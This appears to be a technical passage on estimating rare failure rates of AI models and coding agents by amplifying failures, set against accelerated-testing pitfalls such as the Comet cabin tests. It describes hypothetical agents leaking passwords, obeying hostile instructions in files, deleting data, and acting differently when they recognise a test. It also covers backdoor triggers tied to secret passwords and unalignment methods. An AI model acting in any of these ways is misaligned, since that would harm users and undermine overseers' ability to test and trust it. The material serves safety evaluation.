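A test set can also miss a rare kind of query from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method tends to overestimate the risk, but can underestimate it when the test set contains no example of a rare, high-risk kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a case in which the line is fitted only to scores from common queries, while the worst score in deployment comes from a rare kind. A fit to the common queries cannot predict how the rare ones will behave. If one query in 50,000 is of the rare kind,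 a test set of 1,000 has a 2 percent chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83 percent chance.

### Reweighting the failures of an altered model

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate the normal model's failure rate from an altered model's outputs. The tester samples outputs from the altered model and weights each failure by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled outputs.

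Suppose the coding agent can reveal a password only by printing it on the screen or saving it in a log file. The company alters the agent so that it does each far more often.

| Failure | Probability, normal agent | Probability, altered agent | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 altered runs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the password | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 400 | 0.08 |
| Saves it in a log file | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |

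The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 3 percent of the estimate. With the normal agent, the company would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs and would need about 10 million runs to reach the same precision.

The weight acts as an acceleration factor, but the tester calculates it separately for each output. Importance sampling therefore needs no assumption about how failures increase with stress. However, the altered model must be able to produce every failure that the normal model can, and must produce the important ones often enough for them to appear in the sample.

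In practice, the savings are much smaller than in this example. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an output's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely, it makes the whole output about 17,000 times more likely. The weights can then vary so much that a few outputs determine the estimate.

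Importance sampling is much older than language models. Analysts have used it in finance and manufacturing, and testers of self-driving cars have used it in simulation. For example, testers have made other cars cut in more often than on real roads and given each resulting crash a smaller weight. Jones and colleagues cite Uesato and colleagues' 2018 study of rare failures in autonomous driving as a forerunner of their own work.

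### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Safety fine-tuning makes certain failures rarer, and the changes it makes to the token probabilities show which way to push the model to make those failures common again. Reichherzer and colleagues use this in their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which they published in October 2026. It needs the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it. At each step, it gives the next token the probability

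*p*_α = *p*_before × (*p*_before / *p*_after)^α / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the model from before fine-tuning, and −1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values above 0 go past the earlier model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning.

The main example is the constant-time comparison of secret tokens described earlier, in which an ordinary equality test counts as a failure. Suppose the model's choice of comparison depends on a single output token, and fine-tuning lowered the probability of the unsafe token from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Each increase of 1 in α then roughly doubles the odds of failure, and at an α of 4.5 the unsafe token has a probability of about 19 percent.

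This simple case also shows why a straight line might work. While failures are rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the failure rate, so the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line. The line bends as failures become common, because a rate cannot exceed 100 percent. For outputs of many tokens, Reichherzer and colleagues note that no general rule guarantees a straight line, and they rely on the one they observed.

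The next step in ALE is to find a value of α at which failures are common but the line has not yet bent. At each of many values, the researchers generate a small number of outputs (128 in the main example) and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the token probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. The divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to judge whether any output is a failure.

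The divergence rises with α and usually levels off once nearly every output is a failure. If only the failure rate changed, it would level off at −ln *q*, where *q* is the failure rate before fine-tuning. A plateau at 9.2 would imply a rate of 1 in 10,000. Other features of the outputs change too, so this estimate of the rate is unreliable, but the researchers use it to sketch the shape of the failure curve. They then set the highest α at the end of the curve's last straight stretch, which was 4.5 in the main example.

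Stress on a language model has no unit, and the same α can be mild for one fine-tuned model and extreme for another. The divergence also partly solves this problem. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against divergence for six fine-tuned versions of one model on one prompt, the curves roughly coincided over four powers of ten.

Finally, the researchers judge one batch of outputs at the chosen α. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12.1 percent. To extend a line from this point, they also need its slope, *s*, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. They can estimate it from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as failures, so its proportional growth rate is the average of the proportional growth rates of those probabilities, weighted by their size. Failures appear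 in the sample in proportion to their probabilities, so a simple average of the sampled failures' growth rates estimates the slope.

The estimated failure rate at another value, β, is then

*P*(β) = *P*(α) × exp[−(α − β)*s*]

Suppose the slope is 1.7. The model before fine-tuning is 4.5 units away, which gives an estimated rate of 0.121 × exp(−7.65), or about 1 in 17,000. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, which gives about 1 in 95,000. A slope of 1.5 would make the second estimate about three times higher, and a slope of 1.9 would make it about three times lower, so the estimate at this distance is sensitive to small errors in the slope.

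### Accuracy and limits of the method

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model version and task, 29 that involved completing a single expression and 12 that involved writing a whole function. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, at rates down to a few in 100,000, and was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The direct counts were also uncertain, because some rested on only five failures, which is compatible with a true rate two or three times as high or as low.

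The method made good use of a small number of judged outputs. The researchers also sampled 1,024 outputs directly for each of 49 combinations in the single-expression tests, and found no failures for 30 of those combinations. However, ALE's unlabelled scan takes extra computing. In the single-expression tests, which made up 29 of the 41 cases, the researchers judged about 14,000 outputs but generated about 50,000. A program did the judging, so labelling took little effort. Judging fewer outputs would matter more if experts had to read each one.

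The result depends heavily on choosing the right α. In a separate experiment with 35 combinations, raising the chosen value by 1 left only 6 estimates within a factor of three, while lowering it by 2 left 29. A tester who assumes that more failures always make a better test would get worse estimates.

ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified outputs fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing direct counts for one task in which 698 of 1,024 outputs had failed. Without the rule, ALE would have overestimated that task's two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. The rule is sensible, but excluding this task from the 41 cases somewhat inflates the published success rate. Including the two misses would lower it from 37 of 41 to 37 of 43.

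All the evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on fixed prompts that asked for short pieces of code. A coding agent that takes 200 actions has many more ways to fail, and its tasks vary. ALE also requires fine-tuning that changed how often the failure occurs, so it provides little information about a failure that the developer never trained against.

### Other ways to amplify failures

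Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate along a similar path, which they call a logit path. They mix the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Starting near the original model, they move toward the altered one until the mixture complies with a harmful request at least half the time. They then measure the compliance rate at several mixtures between that point and the original model, and extend a straight line through these measurements to the original.

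One test of the method used harmful prompts that the original model had never complied with in 100 runs. The method distinguished prompts that would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs from those that would not, using up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling needed to do this equally well. This shows that the estimates rank prompts well, but it is weaker evidence that the rates themselves are accurate, because a method that made every rate ten times too high would produce the same ranking.

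Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, combine importance sampling with activation steering. They compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to its activity while it writes. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but these answers are less like the normal model's, so the importance weights vary more. To limit this variation, they mix in the normal model's probabilities, or steer only the first few tokens and let the normal model finish the answer. They choose the settings with a pilot test in which a judge labels the outputs.

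The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a probability of about 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. Rewording a question can also greatly change the risk. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model paraphrased it. The lower figure was too low to check by direct sampling, but samples of the riskiest paraphrases did produce harmful answers sooner.

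An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a whole deployment. To address this, Angell and colleagues combine their estimates with forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. They used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst risk in the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were reliable. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first and a random split would put paraphrases of the same questions in both.

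Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model using a method they call iterative unalignment. The training rewards a signal related to the failure, so it can start without examples of the failure itself, which may be too rare to have been seen. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command. The training also penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original model.

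They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They used small models and artificial events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, for which they could obtain reliable reference values. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for events that rare typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is a wide range, but 128 direct samples would almost never include such an event.

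| Method | Access needed | Outputs that someone must judge | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Full token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning | One batch at the chosen α | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line back to the normal model |
| Logit-path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Full token probabilities from the model and a less safe version | Batches at several mixtures, plus a short search | The same straight-line assumption |
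| Steered sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, and examples of safe and unsafe behaviour | A pilot test and a final batch | The steered model often produces the normal model's failures |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights and the ability to train them | Outputs during training and a final batch, but no examples to start | The training signal leads to all the important forms of failure |

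Developers and anyone testing an open model have the access these methods need. An outside tester who can only query a company's website cannot use any of them.

The published comparisons do not establish which method is best. Pernice and Aranguri found that their method clearly beat importance sampling, but they drew samples from the fully altered model rather than tuning the level of amplification as Angell and colleagues do. Reichherzer and colleagues tuned the level with a labelled pilot. On single expressions, importance sampling then had the smallest typical error, a factor of 1.19, but required about four times as many labels as ALE. With the same number of labels, ALE's single batch had a typical error of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four levels. On whole functions, the comparison depended mainly on whether the amplified model failed in the same ways as the normal one.

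### Coverage

Coverage is the share of failures in normal use whose forms also appear in the amplified test. It matters because a tester cannot reweight a failure that never appears in the sample.

Suppose the normal coding agent saves a password in a log file in 8 of every 100,000 runs and prints it in 2, for a total failure rate of 10 in 100,000. The altered agent prints the password in half of its runs but saves it in a log file only once in 100,000. In about 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 runs each, no log-file failure will appear, and the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the other test, a log-file failure will appear and receive a weight of 8, because the normal agent produces such failures eight times as often, and the estimate will be about 80 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but the company will run only one, so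 it will probably underestimate the risk.

Extrapolation can fail for the same reason. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's article gave the example of a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 runs and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the altered model uses only the rarer insult, the extrapolated rate will be one in a million, which underestimates the total rate of insults by a factor of 11.

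Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage in their whole-function tests by checking how many of the normal model's failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives seven of the 12 cases. It shows each estimate as a multiple of the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Task | Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE extrapolation | Reweighting ALE's batch | Reweighting after a labelled pilot |
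|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0 percent | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| YAML file, version 8 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0 percent | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| YAML file, version 9 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 12 percent | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Web token, later version | 11 in 10,000 | 61 percent | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 39 in 10,000 | 90 percent | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
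| Search pattern, later version | 1.9 in 10,000 | 97 percent | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Key size, earlier version | 72 in 10,000 | 100 percent | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Reweighting was usually very accurate when coverage was nearly complete, but with no coverage it underestimated the first rate by a factor of more than 60, however the researchers chose the level of amplification. The spread of the results did not reveal the error. The 95 percent interval for reweighting ALE's batch was narrow but far too low, at 0.8 to 2 percent of the direct count, because such an interval reflects only the variation among failures that appeared in the sample.

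The YAML tasks show how amplification can miss failures that remain after fine-tuning. The model had to write a function that converts YAML files and rejects malicious ones. Fine-tuning had taught it to load files with a safe function instead of an unsafe one, so reversing the fine-tuning should mainly bring back the unsafe function. But all the failures that the researchers counted directly in versions 8 and 9 used the safe function and did not handle the error that a malicious file causes. The fine-tuning had largely removed one failure and left a different one, which amplification rarely reproduced.

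ALE's extrapolation came within 14 percent of the direct count for version 8, even though its amplified failures included none of the programs that failed in normal use. For version 9, the extrapolation was too low by a factor of eight, so the good result for version 8 was partly luck. Poor coverage affected extrapolation less than reweighting in these tests, but the tests give no reason to expect that it always will.

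Stronger amplification can also reduce coverage. In one experiment with single expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues raised α by 2, and one output supplied 99.1 percent of the estimate for one rate. When they raised α by 3, that output did not appear in the sample, and reweighting underestimated the rate by a factor of 283.

To measure coverage, a tester needs a set of failures from the normal model, which an amplified test is meant to replace. Yang and colleagues warn that even a batch with stable weights cannot prove good coverage, because the missing failures are the ones that would have large weights. Comparing ALE's extrapolation with a reweighted estimate from the same batch helps somewhat. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 in the first row of the table, which would alert a careful tester. But for version 9 of the YAML task they differ by a factor of only three, and both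 are far too low.

In the worst case, a sample contains no relevant failures and the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in a related task, estimating how often random inputs lead a small model to choose a particular token. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens. The paper's method works with the model's internal activity instead of searching for inputs, and it approaches the event in stages. If each stage keeps about a tenth of the samples from the one before, six stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a million.

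Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter more. Their own method was the best or close to it when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A company worried about a catastrophic failure should therefore give more weight to the higher of two conflicting estimates until it knows why they differ. In the first row of the table, that would mean planning for about 1.6 failures in 10,000 runs instead of 1.6 in a million.

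## Where results beyond the envelope mislead

A failure rate for normal use that is estimated from tests under harsh conditions is reliable only if the test produced the same kinds of failure as normal use, the specimen was like the product, and the conversion formula was right. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten even when its confidence interval is narrow. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that such predictions raise serious concerns because they always extrapolate from harsh conditions to milder ones.

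### A second mechanism hidden behind the first

A manufacturer tests an electronic device at 125 °C, although customers will run it at 55 °C. In the test, failure mechanism A, which has an activation energy of 1.0 eV, causes 100 failures per million device-hours. Mechanism B, at 0.3 eV, causes 10. Nobody examines the failed devices, so the manufacturer attributes all 110 failures to A.

Under the Arrhenius relation, the higher temperature speeds up A about 500 times. Dividing 110 by 500 gives a prediction of 0.22 failures per million hours in normal use. But the heat speeds up B only 6.5 times, so in normal use B causes 1.55 failures per million hours and A causes 0.20. The true rate is 1.75, eight times the prediction, and B accounts for almost nine-tenths of it. Escobar and Meeker warn more generally that estimates for normal use could be seriously wrong if stress speeds up several mechanisms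 by different amounts and the analysis ignores this.

The table shows what the manufacturer would find at other temperatures, in failures per million device-hours.

| Temperature | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9 percent |
| 105 °C | 21.4 | 6.3 | 27.7 | 23 percent |
| 85 °C | 3.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 49 percent |
| 55 °C (normal use) | 0.20 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 89 percent |

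On a plot of the logarithm of the failure rate against 1/*kT*, two failure mechanisms produce a line that flattens towards normal use. Here the slope falls from 0.89 eV between 125 and 105 °C to 0.75 eV between 105 and 85 °C.

The curve is hard to see in real data, though. A straight line through the two highest temperatures predicts 6.0 failures per million hours at 85 °C, and the true figure is 7.6. Over a million device-hours, the manufacturer would expect six failures and observe about eight, a difference that chance easily explains. The change in mechanism is much easier to see in the failed devices, because B's share rises from a tenth to a half as the temperature falls. The manufacturer can avoid the error by examining the failures at every temperature and converting each mechanism's failure rate with its own factor.

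That fails if B never appears. In a test of only 100,000 device-hours at 125 °C, the manufacturer should expect ten failures from A and one from B, so there is a 37 percent chance of seeing none from B. The manufacturer can still use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate of a mechanism it missed, which here is 30 per million hours in the test. If that mechanism's activation energy is 0.3 eV, its rate in normal use could be as high as 4.6 per million hours, more than 20 times A's. A manufacturer that reports only A's rate of 0.20 is assuming that no such mechanism exists.

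Two reactions can also contribute to the same failure. If both weaken an adhesive, the failed joints may all look alike, so sorting them will not separate the reactions. Escobar and Meeker say engineers then generally need a model of each important step. If engineers can observe the reactions separately, they may be able to measure how temperature affects each one.

Amplified tests of language models have the same weakness when coverage is poor, because the altered model may rarely produce the failure that matters most in normal use.

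### Failures that only the test produces

High stress can also cause failures that would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker describe a study of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. A diode counted as failed when its light fell to 60 percent of its initial level. None had failed by the end of the test, so the engineers extrapolated each diode's decline to predict when it would fail.

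A new kind of failure appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The engineers at first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. They then left that setting out of the analysis.

A plausible wrong answer can be more dangerous than an absurd one because the error is harder to notice. For example, extra failures at the highest stress can make a product look more reliable than it is. Suppose a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV causes 10 failures per million hours at 105 °C and 29 at 125 °C. The true rate at 55 °C is then 0.38 per million hours. If a melting component doubles the failures at 125 °C, the line through the two points becomes much steeper, and extending it to 55 °C gives a rate of about 0.05, eight times too low.

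When a search for weaknesses produces a failure that normal use would never cause, the usual harm is a needless redesign. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which engineers made an expensive effort to remove such a failure. Finding the root cause first usually costs much less, and it shows whether the same failure process could occur in service.

The company with the coding agent might also have to decide whether a failure matters. In test tasks of 2,000 actions, the agent's earlier instructions no longer fit in its context window, and it starts merging code without permission. The company allows tasks of at most 200 actions, but the failure is caused by a full context window, and a few very large log files could fill the window in a short task. The company should check how full the window gets in ordinary work before it builds a fix or ignores the failure.

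### A test that changed the specimen

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in May 1952. Its cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than in most airliners of the time. British rules required a proof test at one and a third times the working pressure, but de Havilland tested to twice the working pressure.

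The company went further because it believed that a cabin which survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, shared that belief.

By 1953 engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, so de Havilland retested the front cabin section it had already overloaded. It applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times before the skin failed at the corner of a window. Because the company was planning for a life of about 10,000 flights, it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

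Two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. The inquiry concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of the first, near Elba. Investigators recovered little of the second, near Naples, but the same explanation seemed to fit. They put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin until it failed at the corner of an escape hatch window.

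| Cabin | Pressurisations | History |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000 | About 30 overloads of up to twice the working pressure, then 2,000 cycles slightly above it and 16,000 at about the working pressure |
| Comet tested in the water tank | 3,057 | 1,230 flights, and the rest in the tank |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 | Airline service |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 | Airline service |

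Published cycle counts for the test section differ because the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives only the last 16,000 cycles. The inquiry report includes the earlier 2,000, for a total of 18,000, which is also the figure in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures.

The overloads had changed the metal at the window corners. Investigators estimated the stress there at about 43,000 pounds per square inch under the working pressure. De Havilland doubted this because the cabin had survived twice the working pressure, and twice the estimated stress is about 30 percent above the metal's breaking strength. The inquiry's technical assessors answered that the metal was ductile and could give way slightly at the most highly stressed point, which relieved the stress.

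The overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners, which is called cold-working, and the FAA explains that this made the corners more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had been through an overload that large, so the fatigue test measured the life of a cabin that was more resistant to fatigue than the ones passengers would fly in.

The overloads probably do not explain the whole difference. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead, fairly close to the critical windows, and the assessors could not say whether the bulkhead made the structure stronger or weaker. Fatigue life also varies between cabins of the same design. The FAA reasonably attributes the test section's long life "in large part" to cold-working, but nobody can calculate the exact share from one specimen.

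De Havilland's test found the right weakness, the window corners, but its engineers discounted the crack because it had appeared so late. They missed the warning in the specimen's history, which was that it had already been overloaded. The remedy was to test a cabin that had not been overloaded. In 1956 a British rule required this, specifying that the fatigue test use a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

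The Elba aircraft also shows how little a proof test reveals about fatigue. After a door repair in November 1953, its cabin was tested at 11 pounds per square inch, one and a third times the working pressure, and the aircraft broke up two months later.

Running a language model does not change its weights, so a tester can use the same model repeatedly without altering it. But if a developer fine-tunes a model on the prompts that made it fail, then tests it on the same prompts, the result will overstate how well the model handles new ones. The developer should keep some prompts out of training and be suspicious if the model does much better on the prompts it was trained on than on new ones of the same kind.

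### Thresholds and interactions

Most conversion formulas assume that failures change smoothly with stress, but some mechanisms start or stop at a threshold. Switching electronic equipment on and off makes its parts expand and contract, which eventually cracks solder joints and plastic casings. Engineers usually assume that the number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the temperature swing. Escobar and Meeker report a suggested power of about 5 for the plastic around a chip. By that rule, a swing of 100 °C wears out the plastic 5⁵, or 3,125, times as fast as a swing of 20 °C.

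They add that temperature swings below some threshold may do little or no damage. If that threshold were 30 °C, a 20 °C swing would hardly wear the plastic, and the formula would predict failures that never happen.

The highest stress level is also not always the most severe test, because a failure can occur only within a narrow range. An article in Electronic Design describes a stack of pneumatic valves in which one kind of failure appeared only under random vibration at a particular level. Products vibrate most strongly at their natural frequencies, so a test at one fixed setting can miss a weakness that another setting would expose.

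The remedy is to test at several levels, including some just outside the envelope. Testing at a single extreme level, which *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* criticises, cannot show whether the response has a threshold or follows a curve.

Two stresses can also interact. Suppose heat alone makes a part fail 10 times as fast and high voltage alone makes it fail 20 times as fast. Together they make it fail 200 times as fast if heat multiplies the failure rate by the same factor at every voltage. If that factor changes with voltage, multiplying the results of separate tests gives the wrong rate for the combination. Meeker and colleagues include misunderstood interactions in their list of pitfalls.

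The coding agent could have such an interaction. Here are invented rates at which it sends company data to an outsider:

| | Ordinary files | A file containing a hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long task | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5 |

Long tasks alone multiply the failure rate by 5, and hostile files alone multiply it by 10. Multiplying these effects predicts a rate of 1 in 200 for a long task with a hostile file, but the actual rate is 40 times higher. During a long task, the agent loses the instruction not to obey commands in files, which does little harm unless a file contains a hostile command.

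Testers who tried each condition separately for 100 runs would probably see no failures. They would expect about 20 failures in 100 runs with both conditions. Even a small test of combined conditions is therefore worth running, although six conditions already make 15 pairs.

Sometimes two variables appear to interact only because of how engineers describe the stress. Escobar and Meeker show that voltage and thickness can appear to interact strongly in tests of insulation, because the effect of an extra volt depends on the insulation's thickness. Measuring volts per millimetre can remove the interaction. Similarly, the share of the context window that a task fills might be a simpler predictor of an agent's failures than the number of actions and the length of each file.

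Adding an interaction term to the formula can also make extrapolation worse. In an analysis of data related to the diode study, such a term improved the fit at high temperature and current, but the extrapolated formula predicted shorter lives in normal use than in the test. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models with the right shape have generally been more useful than elaborate ones.

### When a model recognises the test

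A wing responds to a load the same way whether it comes from a gust or a test rig, but a language model's output depends on everything in its input, including signs that it is being tested. These signs might include an obviously invented server name or a password file that is suspiciously easy to find. If the model behaves differently when such cues are present, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the measured failure rate may not apply to real work.

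The error can go in either direction. A model might follow the rules more carefully when its input suggests a test. It might also attack a system it would have left alone if the system had seemed real. That may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated supply-chain tests.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. Imagine that the coding agent does so in 200 of 1,000 runs and that none of these 200 fail. Of the other 800 runs, 8 fail. The overall failure rate is 0.8 percent, but it is 1 percent in the runs where the agent did not mention a test.

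That correction may be too small, because a model can respond to cues without mentioning them. If the agent also behaved more carefully in half of the 800 silent runs, all 8 failures came from the other 400, a failure rate of 2 percent. If it did so in nine-tenths of them, the rate would be 10 percent. Counting written remarks does not distinguish between these rates.

The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways. A model is more likely to remark on a strange scenario, and strange scenarios may be easier or harder than ordinary ones. A better method is to run the same task twice, changing only the cues. If replacing an invented company name with a realistic one doubles the failure rate, the original figure was too low. Testers can also compare the results with records of similar tasks from real use, once the developer has some.

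Removing the cues that people notice does not guarantee that none remain, as AISI found when its sandboxed agent identified it by name.

### The limits of black-box testing

A black-box tester sees a model's outputs but cannot inspect the model itself. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong such a tester can be about a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger can be a sign that the model is in real use, but it can also be an ordinary condition. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested in very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly.

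The result uses four quantities. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use. *L* is how much more often the model fails on triggers than on other inputs, and *m* is the number of test inputs. For either the unsafe model or a safe one that otherwise behaves identically, the average error in the tester's estimate of the failure rate must be at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

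The last factor, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is the chance that the test contains no trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Their true failure rates differ by at least δ*L*, so the estimate's error, averaged over the two models, is at least half of δ*L*. The quarter in the formula is therefore conservative.

For the coding agent, a trigger might be a task that involves an old payment system. These tasks make up 1 in 10,000 of the test tasks but 1 in 10 of the tasks staff actually assign. The agent always fails on them and never fails on anything else, so its failure rate in use is 10 percent. In a test of 1,000 tasks, there is a 90 percent chance that none involves the payment system. If none does, the company sees no failures and uses the rule of three to calculate an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate.

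The bound is correct for tasks like those in the test but far too low for the work the agent will do. Srivastava's formula gives a minimum average error of about 2.3 percentage points here, whatever statistical method the company uses. The company would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of including even one payment task.

These figures assume that the tester draws inputs at random, doesn't know how the system will be used, and sees no difference between the models except on triggers. A company that knows about the payment system can add payment tasks to the test. Adding such known conditions is the best remedy for ordinary triggers like snow.

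Choosing inputs cleverly does not help if the triggers follow no pattern. The paper proves this by scattering triggers at random, so that every input the tester chooses has the same chance ε of being a trigger. But triggers are then just as rare in use on average, so the error the proof guarantees is tiny. Srivastava makes triggers common in use yet practically impossible to find by assuming that somebody holds a secret key, such as an attacker who knows a hidden password built into the model. The proof then depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography.

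The results describe the worst possible model and do not show that any real model behaves this way. The formula for random testing follows from a standard argument, but the later extension to models that differ only partly on triggers is less reliable. It gives a bound of zero in the case where the paper says it should match an earlier, positive bound.

Srivastava also shows that a tester who can inspect the model could estimate the risk with an imperfect detector of its internal state. But the calculation requires a sample of inputs from real use, and a tester who has one could often just run the model on it and count the failures. The detector would be more useful where nobody can judge every output.

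### When users and attackers adapt

Releasing an AI system can change the inputs it receives, whereas passing a strength test does not make the weather worse for an airliner. An attacker who finds a method that works can share it, and customers may give the system harder tasks as they come to trust it. A safeguard that worked in the test may also weaken, because a person who reviews each change may read less carefully after hundreds of good ones.

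If 50 of the coding agent's 50,000 monthly runs include a file with a hostile instruction, and the agent obeys 2 percent of these instructions, the company should expect one such failure a month. If someone then publishes wording that works 60 percent of the time and every attacker adopts it, the company should expect 30 a month, although neither the agent nor the number of attacks has changed. The original estimate was correct for the attacks that existed when the testers made it.

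Signs of adaptation appear only once the system is in use. The company should track the kinds of task, the attacks it detects and the failure rate for each, because failures can rise sharply in one small group without much changing the overall average. When the tasks, attacks or failure rates change, it should repeat the test with the new inputs.

### Warning signs

Several of these errors leave evidence that a tester can look for before relying on a converted rate, but finding none does not prove the rate is right.

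| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted line curves or becomes flatter towards normal use | A second mechanism that depends less on the stress | Sort the failures and convert each mechanism separately |
| One type of failure makes up a growing share as stress falls | That type may dominate in normal use | Collect more failures at low stress |
| A new type of failure appears at the highest stress | The test is creating failures | Find the cause, and leave that level out of the estimate if normal use could not produce the failure |
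| Predicted life is shorter in normal use than in the test | Wrong data or an overcomplicated formula | Check the highest levels and fit a simpler formula |
| The test specimen lasts much longer than units in service | Earlier tests changed it, or it was never representative | Test an unused, complete specimen |
| A failure appears at one level but not at higher ones | A threshold, a resonance or recognition of a blatant attack | Test more levels, especially near the edge of the envelope |
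| Combined stresses cause far more failures than separate tests predict | An interaction | Test the combinations that occur in use |
| Two methods of estimation disagree | A wrong assumption in at least one, or poor coverage | Plan for the higher estimate until the reason is clear |
| The failure rate changes when only the test's cues change | Evaluation awareness | Use realistic tasks and compare with records from use |
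| A kind of input is common in use but rare in the test | Triggers that the test may have missed | Add those inputs deliberately |
| The failure rate or the mix of inputs shifts after release | Users or attackers have adapted | Repeat the test with the new inputs |

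## Deciding whether the system is ready

An estimated failure rate can't show whether a system is ready until someone has decided what rate is acceptable. Suppose the company with the coding agent worries that the agent will delete data without permission, and its managers will accept this at most once per million tasks. At 50,000 tasks a month, that is one deletion every 20 months on average. The company should set this limit before choosing its tests, and diagnose the failures they produce before deciding whether to fix the agent, restrict its use, add a safeguard or not deploy it.

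### Setting the target and the stopping rule

Stelling and colleagues recommend that AI developers state the maximum risk they will accept in terms of probability and severity. A developer that skips this step still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses. Severity matters for the coding agent because deleting a file that staff can restore from a backup is a nuisance, while deleting the only copy of the customer records could ruin the company. The target here covers both kinds of loss. If the company later decides to count only permanent losses, it should say that it has changed the claim.

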